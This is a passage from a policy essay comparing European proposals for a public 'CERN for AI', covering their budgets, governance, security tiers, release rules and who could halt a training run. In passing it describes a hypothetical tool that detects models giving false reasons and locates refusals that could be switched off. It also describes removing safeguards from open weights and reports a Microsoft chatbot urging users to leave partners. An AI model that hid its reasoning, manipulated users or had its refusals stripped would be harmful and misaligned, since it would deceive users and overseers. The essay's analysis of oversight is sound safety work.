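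The Finnish institute does not mention safety in any of its five research areas, although Francesco Croce, who works there, also contributed to OS-Harm. Because the institutes in the network are independent, researchers at any of them can pursue safety work, but ELLIS has never reserved a share of money or computing for it, so the amount done depends on whom each institute hires.

In *Our view on the global conversation about the societal risks of AI* (2023), the ELLIS Board argued that talk of an uncontrollable superhuman AI could divert attention from present harms such as discrimination, manipulation and the power of a few companies. It wanted a network of independent laboratories to find solutions to these harms. The Board accepted that nobody could rule out the worse outcomes, and it did not claim to speak for all members.

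Later the same month, ELLIS defended the open release of models, arguing that the benefits of openness had historically outweighed the risks. That may well be true of most research software, but it is weaker evidence for releasing models with dangerous abilities.

### Later views on a central laboratory

ELLIS-affiliated scientists have mostly favoured several sites over a single one, though they have warmed to the CERN comparison. In 2020 Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist on the ELLIS Board, told Times Higher Education that ELLIS wanted a network of excellence closer to EMBL than to a central hub. On 30 June 2023 ELLIS renewed its call for an intergovernmental organisation with institutions in all parts of Europe, and dismissed a single site as "symbolic strength". Kristian Kersting, who now co-directs an ELLIS research programme, was less wary of the CERN model and wrote hopefully about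 a CERN for AI in 2021.

By 11 February 2025, when the Commission announced a large investment plan for AI, ELLIS (2025) was calling itself "ideally positioned to evolve into a CERN or EMBL-like organization". Around the same time, Schölkopf, Oliver and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in newspapers that Europe had to invest in researchers as well as infrastructure. They were repeating the argument of 2018, but ELLIS now also wanted more computing power, which it had once thought a hundred million euros per site could cover.

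Serge Belongie succeeded Schölkopf as president of ELLIS in 2025. At the opening of the Finnish institute that November, he restated the goal of a "truly multi-centric AI research laboratory". Schölkopf has since joined the advisory committee of the European Future AI Initiative.

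## The science advisers' institute and the CEPS plan

CLAIRE and ELLIS began as campaigns by AI researchers, mostly on behalf of their own field. In July 2023 the European Commission asked its Scientific Advice Mechanism how to speed up the responsible use of AI in all the sciences. Within the mechanism, SAPEA, a consortium of European academy networks, reviews the evidence, and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors then writes the recommendations. The group's seven members in 2024 came from fields including plant biology, the history of Christianity and biorobotics, which was the closest to AI.

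The Commission asked what AI could do for scientific productivity, how it might change the way science works, what skills researchers would need, and how the Commission could help them adopt AI responsibly. It did not ask whether Europe should build frontier models or how to make such models safe.

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published its recommendations in *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), and SAPEA (2024) published its evidence review under the same title. According to European Interest's *A new European institute for AI in science* (2024), commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Iliana Ivanova received both documents on 15 April 2024.

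SAPEA considered the gap in resources between companies and public research the main obstacle. It relied on work by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who found that in 2021 industry's AI models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. Canada's national computing platform could meet only a fifth of the demand for AI chips. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Most of these figures are North American and all are now old, but the gap has probably widened since.

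### What EDIRAS would have offered

The advisers proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, or EDIRAS. It would serve scientists in every discipline at publicly funded universities and non-profit research institutes. It would give them large amounts of computing power, cloud services, a store of clean and responsibly collected datasets, and help from specialists in other fields. Another unit would develop research standards and train people. The advisers also wanted public money for software made for scientists, such as research assistants and foundation models for science.

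For example, a linguist with recordings of a rare dialect could learn from the training unit how to prepare them, borrow a language model from another university in the network, and adapt it on a EuroHPC supercomputer. She would not have to move to a hub or know much about AI at the start. Users like her mattered to the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which gave special attention to disciplines that rarely use AI and did not want a single flagship goal. The group had heard that many scholars, including top AI experts, hardly knew how to get access to existing facilities.

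EDIRAS would coordinate existing bodies and add new sites as needs changed. Alongside it, a European AI in Science Council would fund projects quickly enough to respond to developments abroad.

SAPEA had described a rather different institution, a "European AI super-centre" for research on AI itself that scientists in other fields could also use. It would offer young AI researchers attractive careers, with protection from teaching and from pressure to publish quickly. The advisers kept most of the facilities but described their purpose as "AI-powered research" rather than "AI research". In their version, scientists would mostly use AI to study other subjects, although the advisers also wanted EDIRAS to help scientists develop AI.

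Neither group wanted a frontier laboratory. SAPEA wrote that the super-centre should not compete with the big technology companies or copy their research, partly because public scientists have to follow stricter rules and would be at a disadvantage.

### What the advisers left open

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors did not specify the institute's sites, budget, staff numbers, legal form or voting rules. They wanted public funding, with a framework for the Commission to match the money that member states give to research facilities. They also wanted the European forums that represent existing research facilities to help set up the institute, which would have given those facilities a say without settling who would be in charge.

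The science advisers described the computing power only as "massive", which doesn't indicate how much. If EDIRAS divided the 7.2 million GPU-hours of the earlier example equally among 1,000 teams, each team could run ten GPUs nonstop for a month. That would greatly help many university departments, but it wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model.

The choice of a network was also poorly supported. SAPEA had left open whether to have one central facility or several local ones. It noted that ambitious European science projects had produced mixed results, and suggested that the Commission first study why some succeeded. The advisers noted that big science projects can take either form, but chose a distributed institute without such a study. SAPEA acknowledged that it had worked quickly, from literature reviews and workshops, and had not reviewed evaluations of how well its policy options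 were likely to work. Its evidence that scientists need more computing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an institute like EDIRAS is the best way to provide it. RAISE, the Commission's pilot scheme of November 2025, later took up part of the design.

### Reliable science and dangerous models

Most of the advice on safety concerns the quality of science. SAPEA worried that AI was making it harder for scientists to reproduce each other's results. Researchers may leave out details of their code, data or computers, or use a company's model that outsiders cannot inspect. Some models are so opaque that even their developers cannot explain a result.

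The advisers recommended better data standards, records of how researchers collect and process data, and watermarks to distinguish AI-generated data. They wanted universities to reward scientists for checking and reproducing results as well as for building new models. On research ethics, they called for updated guidelines, strict limits on AI in peer review, and a ban on using children's data for commercial profiling, even with parental consent.

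These measures are sensible, but they are mainly about using AI well. Suppose a chemist looking for a less poisonous industrial solvent trains a model on 20,000 known compounds and uses it to predict the toxicity of 5,000 untested ones. The model gets 95% of her test cases right, but a colleague notices that many of the test compounds are almost identical to compounds in the training data, a fault known as data leakage. Without them, the accuracy falls to 70%. To use the model safely, the chemist has to separate her data properly, check the best candidates in the laboratory and publish enough for others to repeat the work, all of which the training unit at EDIRAS could have taught her.

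A team studying the safety of a frontier model might want to know whether the model would help an amateur make a poison. The team would need access to the model, ideally to a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, and ask both groups to plan the production of a harmless substance that is about as hard to make as the poison. Chemists would then grade the plans without knowing who had used the model. If the volunteers with the model did much better, somebody would have to decide whether the company could release the model, and the team might have to keep some of its findings secret.

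Making AI more reliable for science can also make it more dangerous. A model that predicts toxicity accurately is more useful to poisoners as well as chemists, so passing a chemist's checks is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

The advisers recommended tools for assessing, monitoring and reporting misuse, such as hacking, aggressive military uses and the development of biological weapons. They also wanted an EU body to monitor the benefits and risks of AI in research, but left AI in general to the Commission's new AI Office, which supervises the rules for general-purpose models.

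SAPEA had gone further and suggested a separate EU institute to research and monitor threats from AI to safety, security, democracy and sustainable development, citing the AI safety institutes that the US and UK were setting up. The institute's staff would report weaknesses and emerging risks to the AI Office and could recommend limits on publication, with access for trusted researchers only. This was the closest thing in the advice to a safety laboratory, though SAPEA did not say whether it would have its own chips. The final recommendations kept only the narrower monitoring body. The advisers had a fair reason, since the Commission had asked them about AI in science, but their choice left EDIRAS with no safety programme for frontier models and no computing time reserved for one.

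### The CEPS plan

Three months after the commissioners received this advice, CEPS tried to combine EDIRAS with its rivals. Andrea Renda, the think tank's research director, wrote the paper, which CEPS published on 11 July 2024 after a round table in Brussels. He compared six European proposals:

| Proposal | Goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE's moonshot | European alternatives to the leading generative AI products | €100 billion |
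| Mission IT, Renda's own idea from 2019 | Coordinated industrial policy for digital innovation | Not given |
| A European language model | An open model for the whole of Europe | €10 billion |
| EDIRAS | An institute for AI in science | Not given |
| A sovereign technology fund | Open digital infrastructure to support AI | €10 billion |
| A generative AI mission | Globally competitive European generative AI | Not given |

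The language model was another CEPS idea. In February 2024, Robert Praas had argued in CEPS's *Launching an ‘AI moonshot’ to develop a European large language model* that scale matters in the AI industry. He wanted the model in three sizes, from one that could run on a phone to one in the range of GPT-4, and thought the project could grow into a CERN for AI.

CEPS judged the six proposals highly compatible because they covered different parts of the path from basic research to products. That seems too generous, since a fund for open software and a moonshot to replace ChatGPT would compete for the same money and many of the same engineers. Renda criticised all six proposals for promising trustworthy AI with very little explanation of which technical advances would achieve it.

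In a footnote, Renda also mentioned a seventh proposal, Chatham House's idea of a global institution for safer AI. He left it out of the comparison because it did not focus on Europe. This was reasonable for a European paper, but it excluded the only proposal he described as being about safety.

### What CEPS wanted to build

CEPS proposed a large initiative to develop trustworthy AI and bring it into use in science, industry and public services by 2035. It would be centrally managed but work through research groups and test sites across Europe. Renda wanted its governance to represent many stakeholders, and a small, separate leadership to have considerable freedom to take risks. The leaders would fund several lines of research at once so that the initiative would not depend on one method. The legal form could be a joint undertaking, a research mission, a Flagship or a new kind of body.

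CEPS put the cost at €100–120 billion over seven years, or about €14–17 billion a year. This is close to the annual cost of CLAIRE's moonshot, and like CLAIRE, CEPS gave no breakdown. Member states and private foundations could pay part of the cost. Some research could start in 2025, but most of the work would fall within the EU's next long-term budget, which runs to the end of 2034.

The paper was meant to start a discussion and left many important questions open. Renda asked what would happen without the initiative, what the alternatives were, and what it would cost scientists and companies. These questions are good but hard to answer once a price has been chosen, and he wanted answers within weeks.

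CEPS based its definition of trustworthy AI on the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, under which a trustworthy system complies with the law, respects ethical principles and is robust both technically and in its social setting. The seven requirements described earlier put this definition into practice. Renda thought the guidance was still too general. A hospital and a factory, for example, need different kinds of human oversight, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) has to target different faults in each. He proposed more detailed guidance for each use, which would also help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

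This work would be useful and goes well beyond a general promise of trust, but it is limited because it starts from a known use. The safety of a general-purpose model also depends on uses that its developers did not intend, such as help with the poison. Tests for these uses have to come before anyone divides the model's work between hospitals and factories. CEPS did not propose a programme of such tests or set aside money or computing for safety research.

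Renda hoped that new methods would make AI more trustworthy. He cited the TAILOR network's concern that generative AI made things up. He also noted that American researchers, many of whom depended on technology companies, seemed to have lost interest in reasoning, where Europe was strong. That view of American research was soon out of date, as American companies began to release models trained to reason step by step.

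### The price of avoiding a frontier laboratory

Because EDIRAS avoided frontier models, it could build on supercomputers and institutes that Europe already had, and it did not require governments to spend billions on one uncertain model. It could also give many countries a share, as ELLIS did, and most of its results would be safe to publish.

The drawback was continued dependence on companies for the best models, which hurts safety research even more than ordinary science. SAPEA noted that some abilities, including harmful ones, seem to appear only in very large models. If so, an institute that can train only small models might never see the behaviour that matters most for safety.

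The CEPS plan would have given its leaders the flexibility to drop a method that failed, and a hospital system or a factory robot might have been valuable even if Europe never caught up with the best American model. But they would have had to spread their money over research, computing, data, skills and three large sectors of the economy. CEPS did not rule out training very large models, and it wanted Europe to catch up with the leading regions. But without a commitment to a laboratory, governments would have had no assurance of getting a frontier model to use or study.

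Later advocates thought such plans were too limited. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki complained that earlier proposals "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia". They wanted a European institute that could produce world-leading trustworthy models, and worried that Europe would otherwise depend on models from abroad.

The complaint is accurate for EDIRAS, although the advisers could reply that the Commission had asked them about science. It is unfair to CLAIRE, which wanted to replace ChatGPT, and to CEPS, whose plan covered industry and public services. If anything, that plan was too broad, and it has not found a sponsor on the scale Renda wanted. Even the Apply AI Strategy, a much more modest EU plan, had no dedicated budget in May 2026, according to CEPS (2026).

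Reddel and Pataki were also making a case about economic and political power. For safety research alone, frontier models could be studied more cheaply by getting access to the ones companies had already built. CEPS called the AI Office possibly the most powerful body in the world for monitoring foundation models and enforcing the rules on them. It wanted to link its initiative to the Office mainly to spread the use of AI through advice, test sites and training. Neither CEPS nor the science advisers proposed that the Office obtain frontier models for independent safety researchers to test.

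## The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that studies new technologies, has produced the most detailed European design for a CERN for AI. It published the first part on 4 September 2024 (The Next Web, *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’*, 2024), a few weeks after Ursula von der Leyen promised to pool Europe's AI resources in the manner of CERN. This first report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), argued for a central institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose models, and estimated its cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then worked out how to organise it.

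### Why one laboratory

Juijn and colleagues thought Europe spread its AI money too thinly. In 2024 the eight EuroHPC supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, most from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year. ALT-EDIC, a consortium through which 16 member states train language models in their own languages, had less than €100 million. The Commission had promised €800 million over three years for AI supercomputing, and Microsoft was then spending that much on data centres about every four days.

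Like ELLIS, Juijn and colleagues thought a large training run could not be spread over many sites, so they limited the computing to between one and five campuses. They also wanted a single "talent hub", because top AI scientists are scarce and learn a lot from working near each other. The hub and the campuses could be far apart, since data centres need land and steady power while scientists tend to prefer a well-connected city. This combines CLAIRE's central hub with the remote computing ELLIS proposed.

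Petropoulos and colleagues chose general-purpose models because these were replacing specialised programs in fields from translation to medical diagnosis, even though nobody could fully explain how the models reached their decisions. They also allowed for specialised models where the benefit to society might be exceptional, as with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

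Juijn and colleagues did not expect Europe to beat American companies at their own methods, so they wanted between three and ten research programmes on approaches that companies had neglected. They gave four examples. One would combine neural networks with logical reasoning, and another would look for mathematical proof that a system cannot break certain limits. A third would build systems that reason in a more human and predictable way. The fourth was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour. Anthropic had shown how this can work by strengthening a pattern linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model then began steering every conversation towards the bridge.

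This research agenda is much more specific than CLAIRE's or CEPS's. It is less open to Andrea Renda's complaint that European proposals promised trustworthy AI without naming the technical advances behind it.

### What €31.5 billion would buy

The 2024 estimate was €30–35 billion over three years. The worked example behind it comes to €31.5 billion, or €10.5 billion a year:

| Item | Three years | Average per year |
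|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | €4.3 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | €1.7 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion | €0.3 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | €10.5 billion |

The laboratory would use 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at about €65,000 each. Each contains two AI processors, so together they could complete the 7.2 million GPU-hours of the earlier example in 18 hours. The staff budget would pay for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year, which is closer to what AI companies offer than to a European professor's salary.

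Some of the entries don't quite match Juijn and colleagues' own assumptions. Their markups for connecting the chips imply about €5.6 billion rather than €5 billion, and their electricity price and power use imply about €0.9 billion rather than €1.5 billion. The two differences almost cancel, so correcting them would barely change the total. The total is also more useful than CLAIRE's €100 billion, because critics can find the mistakes in it.

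Spending would be uneven from year to year, because chips, connections and buildings account for 78% of the total and most of that is due near the start. Staff, energy and other operations would then cost about €2.3 billion a year. But Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. Replacing the chips and connections that often, at the same price, would add €4.5 billion a year, bringing the permanent annual budget to nearly €7 billion before any expansion.

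The Centre wanted the project to have computing that could compete with the leading companies' by 2026. The amount needed was already growing by January 2025, since Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate they would spend the equivalent of the Centre's proposed three-year budget in less than three weeks.

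That comparison is somewhat unfair because those companies also build data centres to serve customers, which a research laboratory would do much less. Comparing electrical power is fairer. The Centre's design had 470 megawatts of computing equipment, possibly split between five campuses. In September 2026 the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts on one site, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

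€31.5 billion was a plausible price for the machines on the list, which would still support serious research, including large training runs, but it was far too little to stay at the frontier. Petropoulos and colleagues partly answered this by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done well with relatively few resources, and they warned against assuming that the richest developer would win. That may be right, but it is a reason to research cheaper methods and does little to support a plan whose largest expense is chips.

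Juijn and colleagues also suggested that if the laboratory failed, it could rent its chips to companies and universities. This would recover some of the money, though less each year as the chips aged.

### A public body with private partners

The Centre commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing legal models, including CERN's treaty and the European Research Council. The best fit was a joint undertaking, which the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Such a body can take money from the EU, governments and companies, admit members from outside the EU, and sell what it develops. It can also pay out profits if its board agrees.

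Speed was a large part of the appeal of a joint undertaking. EuroHPC, which is also one, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, but it had much more trouble hiring. Auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023. The Centre's proposed laboratory would need 3,000. Petropoulos and colleagues blamed hiring rules that earlier joint undertakings had chosen to adopt and confusion over who was in charge, and they wanted the new body to avoid both.

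The founding members would be EU countries, other members of the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security programmes. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

Each full member would have one representative on the board, and the Commission might have a seat to break ties. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority, whose size the blueprint leaves to negotiation. Companies could advise but not vote. The board would appoint the Executive Director, who would run the laboratory and could appoint or dismiss the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations.

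Funding would come in two stages. The EU, the member countries and a few companies would commit the core money at the start. Later, companies could pay for particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property, and the laboratory could license models or rent out spare chips. For the period after the first three years, Petropoulos and colleagues gave no figure but pointed to the long-term commitments CERN gets from its members. They did not say how the EU, member countries and companies would split the funding in any period.

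### Research bets on the ARPA model

The research structure borrows from ARPA (now DARPA), the American agency that pioneered GPS and the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives a programme manager money, a difficult goal and much freedom for a fixed period. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended this approach in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

In the Centre's version, a candidate would spend three months turning an idea into a plan, with help from outside experts. If the leadership approved, the candidate would become a Programme Director for five to seven years and could award grants and choose partners without going through layers of management. Reviews at agreed checkpoints would show whether the programme was working. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept success in only about one programme in ten, if the successes mattered enough.

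ARPA usually pays outside groups rather than hiring its own researchers. That works badly for secret projects or for training a large model over several years, so the Centre added a second track with permanent teams in secure facilities. This addresses one problem with CLAIRE's 2018 plan, which lacked permanent scientists. Funding outside groups would also let more countries host some of the research, which should make the central hub easier for their governments to accept.

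"Systems engineers" would connect the programmes. A chip designer may not want to build hardware for a type of model that nobody uses, while a researcher may not want to develop a model that no chip can run well. A systems engineer would get the two to start together. DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017.

The four areas of research would be foundational work, scaling, applications and hardware. Foundational programmes would get at least 25% of both computing and staff spending, so that not everything went to "quick wins". This is the first reserved share in the European proposals discussed so far, and it is large. At the 80% processor use assumed in the budget, a quarter of the computing would be about 700 million GPU-hours a year. The staff share would be at least €375 million a year.

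Foundational work is broader than safety research, though. It includes interpretability and systems with provable limits, but also methods that make models reason better and invent fewer facts, which any AI company would want. A director could fill the whole quota with work on those methods. Neither report reserves a share of money or computing for testing dangerous abilities.

Some safety work would fall outside the foundational quarter. The hardware area includes tamper-resistant chips that could help verify how people use them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* identifies this part of the laboratory as a possible place to develop chips that let rival states check each other's compliance with a treaty. The Centre describes the technology as unproven.

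### An interpretability project from start to finish

Suppose a computer scientist in Ljubljana wants to build a tool that detects when a language model's stated reasons for an answer are not the ones that produced it. She answers an open call and becomes a probationary Programme Director. During her three months of preparation, the expert panel requires her to define success and list what she needs. She promises to detect nine in ten false explanations within six years, and asks for 14 million GPU-hours a year. This is about twice what the training run in the earlier example used, but only 2% of the computing reserved for foundational work.

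The leadership approves the programme and puts it in the lower security tier, where Juijn and colleagues expected interpretability research to be. She gives grants to university groups in Ghent, Kraków and Edinburgh, which use the computing campuses remotely. The groups train small models to follow a hidden rule, such as preferring the job applicant with the longer CV. When a model's output gives experience as the reason for choosing an applicant, the researchers search the model's internals for traces of the hidden rule. They publish the method, the code and their failed attempts.

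In the fourth year, the tool works well on small models, and the panel wants to know whether it works on the laboratory's best one. The universities cannot use that model because it is in the upper tier, so a permanent team with security clearance repeats the experiment on it. The tool catches most of the false explanations, but the team discovers that it can also locate the patterns that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who had the weights and this information could switch the refusals off.

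Somebody then has to decide what to publish. The blueprint's default is openness, and hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme, but in this case there is such a reason. It would probably be best to publish the tool and the results from small models, and to keep secret where refusals are located in the large model. But the release rules cover models rather than research findings, and Petropoulos and colleagues did not specify who would decide, or how a programme that started in the lower tier could move partly into the upper one.

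In the final phase, the team would release the tool as open-source software or license it to a company. The programme would then close, and its director would have to propose something new if she wanted to stay.

### Security tiers and release rules

Juijn and colleagues described security using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 1 can probably stop an amateur, while Level 5 might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The lower tier would use Levels 1 and 2 and cover most research. The upper tier would use Levels 3 and 4 and cover models with dangerous abilities and some defensive work, such as automated cybersecurity.

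In the upper tier, the laboratory would store model weights centrally and limit which employees could access them. It would inspect its data centres for intruders, set up decoy systems to detect attacks, and occasionally test the integrity of its staff. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* also calls for appropriate security in a later plan by France, Germany and the Commission.

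These precautions go well beyond anything in the CLAIRE or CEPS plans, but they might not be enough. On the scale that Juijn and colleagues reproduced, Level 4 protects against operations costing about $10 million, and the next class of attacker can spend $1 billion. A rival state might be willing to spend that much to steal the results of a €30 billion laboratory. Juijn and colleagues accepted that Level 5 might become necessary as the research grew more valuable. Adding it later would be risky because anyone who had already stolen the weights would still have them.

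Petropoulos and colleagues proposed three ways to release models, depending on the danger:

1. The laboratory would publish the weights of ordinary models so that small companies could build on them.
2. For models too risky to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies in return for programme funding.
3. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and let customers use the models only through its own service.

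This sequence is sensible, and much better than a blanket promise of openness. It lacks a fourth option for a model that the laboratory should not offer to anyone, or should not finish training. Petropoulos and colleagues mentioned abilities in hacking and synthetic biology as reasons to move to a stricter stage, but they set no test score that would require the move.

If companies kept publishing frontier models, Juijn and colleagues wanted the laboratory to build on those instead of training every model from scratch, and to spend more on safety and neglected methods. It would develop its own closed models if open ones became too dangerous to publish. The laboratory would then take on the most dangerous development work just when others were restricting theirs, which makes a stopping rule more important.

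### Who could halt a training run

The blueprint calls for a Safety and Security Framework like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The leadership would write it with the Scaling and Deployment Board, which is made up of independent experts, and the member countries would approve it. When a model became capable enough in synthetic biology, for example, the laboratory would have to add monitoring or protect the weights better. Petropoulos and colleagues did not describe a result that would require the laboratory to stop training.

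The Executive Director could presumably halt a run, since they have the final say among the directors. The member countries could refuse to approve a major expansion or release and could replace the Executive Director. However, they would receive reports only once a quarter, so a 30-day run could start and finish between two reports. The Scaling and Deployment Board could audit the framework and advise against a release but would have no veto. The board and the Director of Security would share responsibility for enforcing the framework, but the Executive Director could dismiss the Director of Security.

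Suppose the laboratory is three weeks into its largest run, and a saved copy of the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers. The Director of Security wants to pause, but the Executive Director wants to finish because the chips are expensive and the model might improve European cyber defences. Under the blueprint, the Executive Director could probably continue the run. The experts could complain to the member countries, but the run might be over before the countries agreed on anything.

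The plan has some real checks. A second group of experts, the Mission Alignment Board, would carry out audits without interference from management and publish some of the results. It would also plan how to add new controls as AI became more powerful, with the triggers written in advance. The blueprint leaves room for that plan to include a right to halt training, but a rule for stopping is easiest to agree on before an expensive model is in training.

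The 2024 report also proposed a Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure unit, or RAID. It would have assessed dangerous models, collected incident reports from companies, and passed warnings to governments. Juijn and colleagues wanted it to be independent of regulators so that companies would feel able to report problems. They gave it no budget and no power to stop the laboratory's own work. It does not appear among the bodies in the 2025 blueprint.

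### Public money and the pressure to release

Juijn and colleagues based much of their case for a public laboratory on the failings they saw in private ones. They described companies that copied each other's methods and cut corners to be first. Microsoft had rushed out a chatbot that tried to talk users into leaving their partners. OpenAI had publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment safety team but didn't provide it, because work on more capable models seemed more urgent.

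A public laboratory has no investors expecting a return, so it could spend years on a method that would probably fail, or hold back a finished model for three months of extra tests, without going bankrupt. Reddel and Pataki, who worked on both reports, argued that their laboratory would deliver "societal, not shareholder, value" and so avoid much of the dangerous competition among AI companies.

But they also gave it a mandate to catch up, which brings back much of that competition. The Next Web quoted Pataki as saying that the laboratory "might be the last chance for the EU to catch up". In a magazine article the next month, *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) again wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and China. A director with this mandate who delays a model for safety reasons is failing at the catching-up half of the job, and ministers will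 find it much harder to see success at the safety half.

Financial incentives would add to the pressure. The article that promised societal rather than shareholder value also suggested "a shareholder system paying dividends" and a share of a multi-trillion-euro market. Juijn and colleagues considered funding the laboratory through joint EU borrowing, and wrote that it would then have to pay for itself. The licensing plan creates an especially bad incentive. Petropoulos and colleagues expected that selling access to the most dangerous models could bring in more than the research programmes cost, so the laboratory might lose the most income by delaying the models that most needed a delay.

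The timetable has the same problem, because the budget covers three years but the research programmes last five to seven. The laboratory would have to ask governments for more money before its first foundational programmes had finished, and the obvious way to persuade them would be to show them an impressive new model.

Public funding would still help. A government can decide to wait and write that decision into its budget, whereas a company that waits may lose its customers. But governments also compete with each other, and the Centre wrote in its later work on trustworthiness that rival states have incentives to put speed before safety. Juijn and colleagues criticised "toothless non-profit boards" at AI companies for failing to restrain their chief executives. This suggests that a good purpose is not much use without the power to enforce it, which the Scaling and Deployment Board would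 also lack.

### Competitive and trustworthy at once

The best argument for building frontier models and researching their safety in one laboratory is that safety researchers could study a model throughout its training, with access to its data and every saved copy, without asking a company for permission. They could also suggest changes while the model was still easy to change. Some of what they learned would improve the product, since a model that invents fewer facts is both safer and more useful.

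Petropoulos and colleagues also expected trustworthiness to attract customers. They cited a finding by Deloitte, a consulting firm, that organisations which trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. This makes sense for some kinds of safety. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, because it can see the mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the victims would probably not be its patients. The laboratory would have to fund safety work that doesn't affect its customers for the sake of the public.

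Neither report gives an example of an institution that has led in frontier AI while consistently putting safety first. The reserved quarter for foundational work is a good start because it would protect interpretability researchers when another team wanted all the chips, but it would not help a safety tester who needed six more weeks before a release. Based on the two reports, one laboratory could probably pursue both competitive models and useful safety research, but the claim that it would choose safety when the two conflicted is much weaker. Outside the management, only the member countries could block a major expansion or release, and they would have founded the laboratory partly to catch up.

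*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the LessWrong forum, raises a related political objection. It argues that, of the many conceivable versions, the realistic one is "a new catch-up lab", and it recommends pushing instead for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Centre's design is more careful than "catch-up lab" suggests, but governments could easily fund the chips and large models and leave out the foundational quota or the independent boards, which have fewer supporters and give them less to announce.

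The Centre's later *AI preparedness* separates the two goals. It lists investment in the basic science of AI safety among the immediate actions for Europe, and puts a CERN for AI under long-term positioning.

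## Versions built around safety research

The Centre for Future Generations wanted one laboratory to be both competitive and safe. Some other proposals made safety research a main purpose, and a few left out the frontier model. An early one came from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, which launched a petition on 29 March 2023 for "A CERN for Open Source large-scale AI Research and its Safety". According to Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), LAION is best known for LAION-5B, a dataset behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

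### LAION's open supercomputer

In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked for a publicly funded facility with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art AI chips. These could complete the 7.2 million GPU-hours of the earlier example in three days. All the EuroHPC supercomputers together had about a third as many chips in 2024. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run the machines, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee them. LAION's petition did not give a cost, a site or a legal form.

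The facility would publish GPT-4-class models and their training data. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that researchers cannot find out what a model has learned or how it works if they can only use it through an API, which passes their requests to a model on the company's computers. They argued that open models would let academics and enthusiasts look for dangers themselves and find them sooner.

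LAION also wanted safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where students can handle harmless bacteria at an open bench but scientists who study Ebola work in sealed suits. LAION did not define the levels for AI, but the lowest might cover small published models, and the highest might require computers with no outside connection. Experts would study developments that most scientists expected to cause serious harm and design countermeasures in time. The laboratories would have their own publicly funded computing, though LAION did not specify how much. This was still a firmer plan for safety than CLAIRE and euRobotics offered later that year.

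LAION's proposal is weak on what should happen after a dangerous discovery. LAION wanted the results of safety research to be open as well. In its *Open letter to EU Parliament*, it again combined "safety through transparency" with a secured sandbox, or isolated test environment, for the highest-risk systems. It did not explain what the facility should do with the weights of a model that failed its tests in the sandbox. Biologists have less difficulty with openness because they are not expected to send virus samples to everyone who asks.

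The petition was also a response to a recent open letter calling for a moratorium on AI research. Schuhmann and colleagues thought a slowdown would hold back public researchers while companies and governments continued in secret. They promised that their safety laboratories would "cover the safety aspect without dampening progress". This was too optimistic, because a safety laboratory is of limited use if it can never delay anything.

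The petition collected 3,627 signatures. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists a submission date of 1 June 2023 but also carries a notice that LAION never submitted the petition.

### Whether to release the weights

The main objection to LAION's plan is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user, add a filter or switch the model off. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that "there is no 'undo' function" after an open release. Users can remove the safeguards, or train the model further to give it dangerous skills, without the developer seeing it.

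The high cost of training gives little protection once the weights are public. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Anyone could then run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

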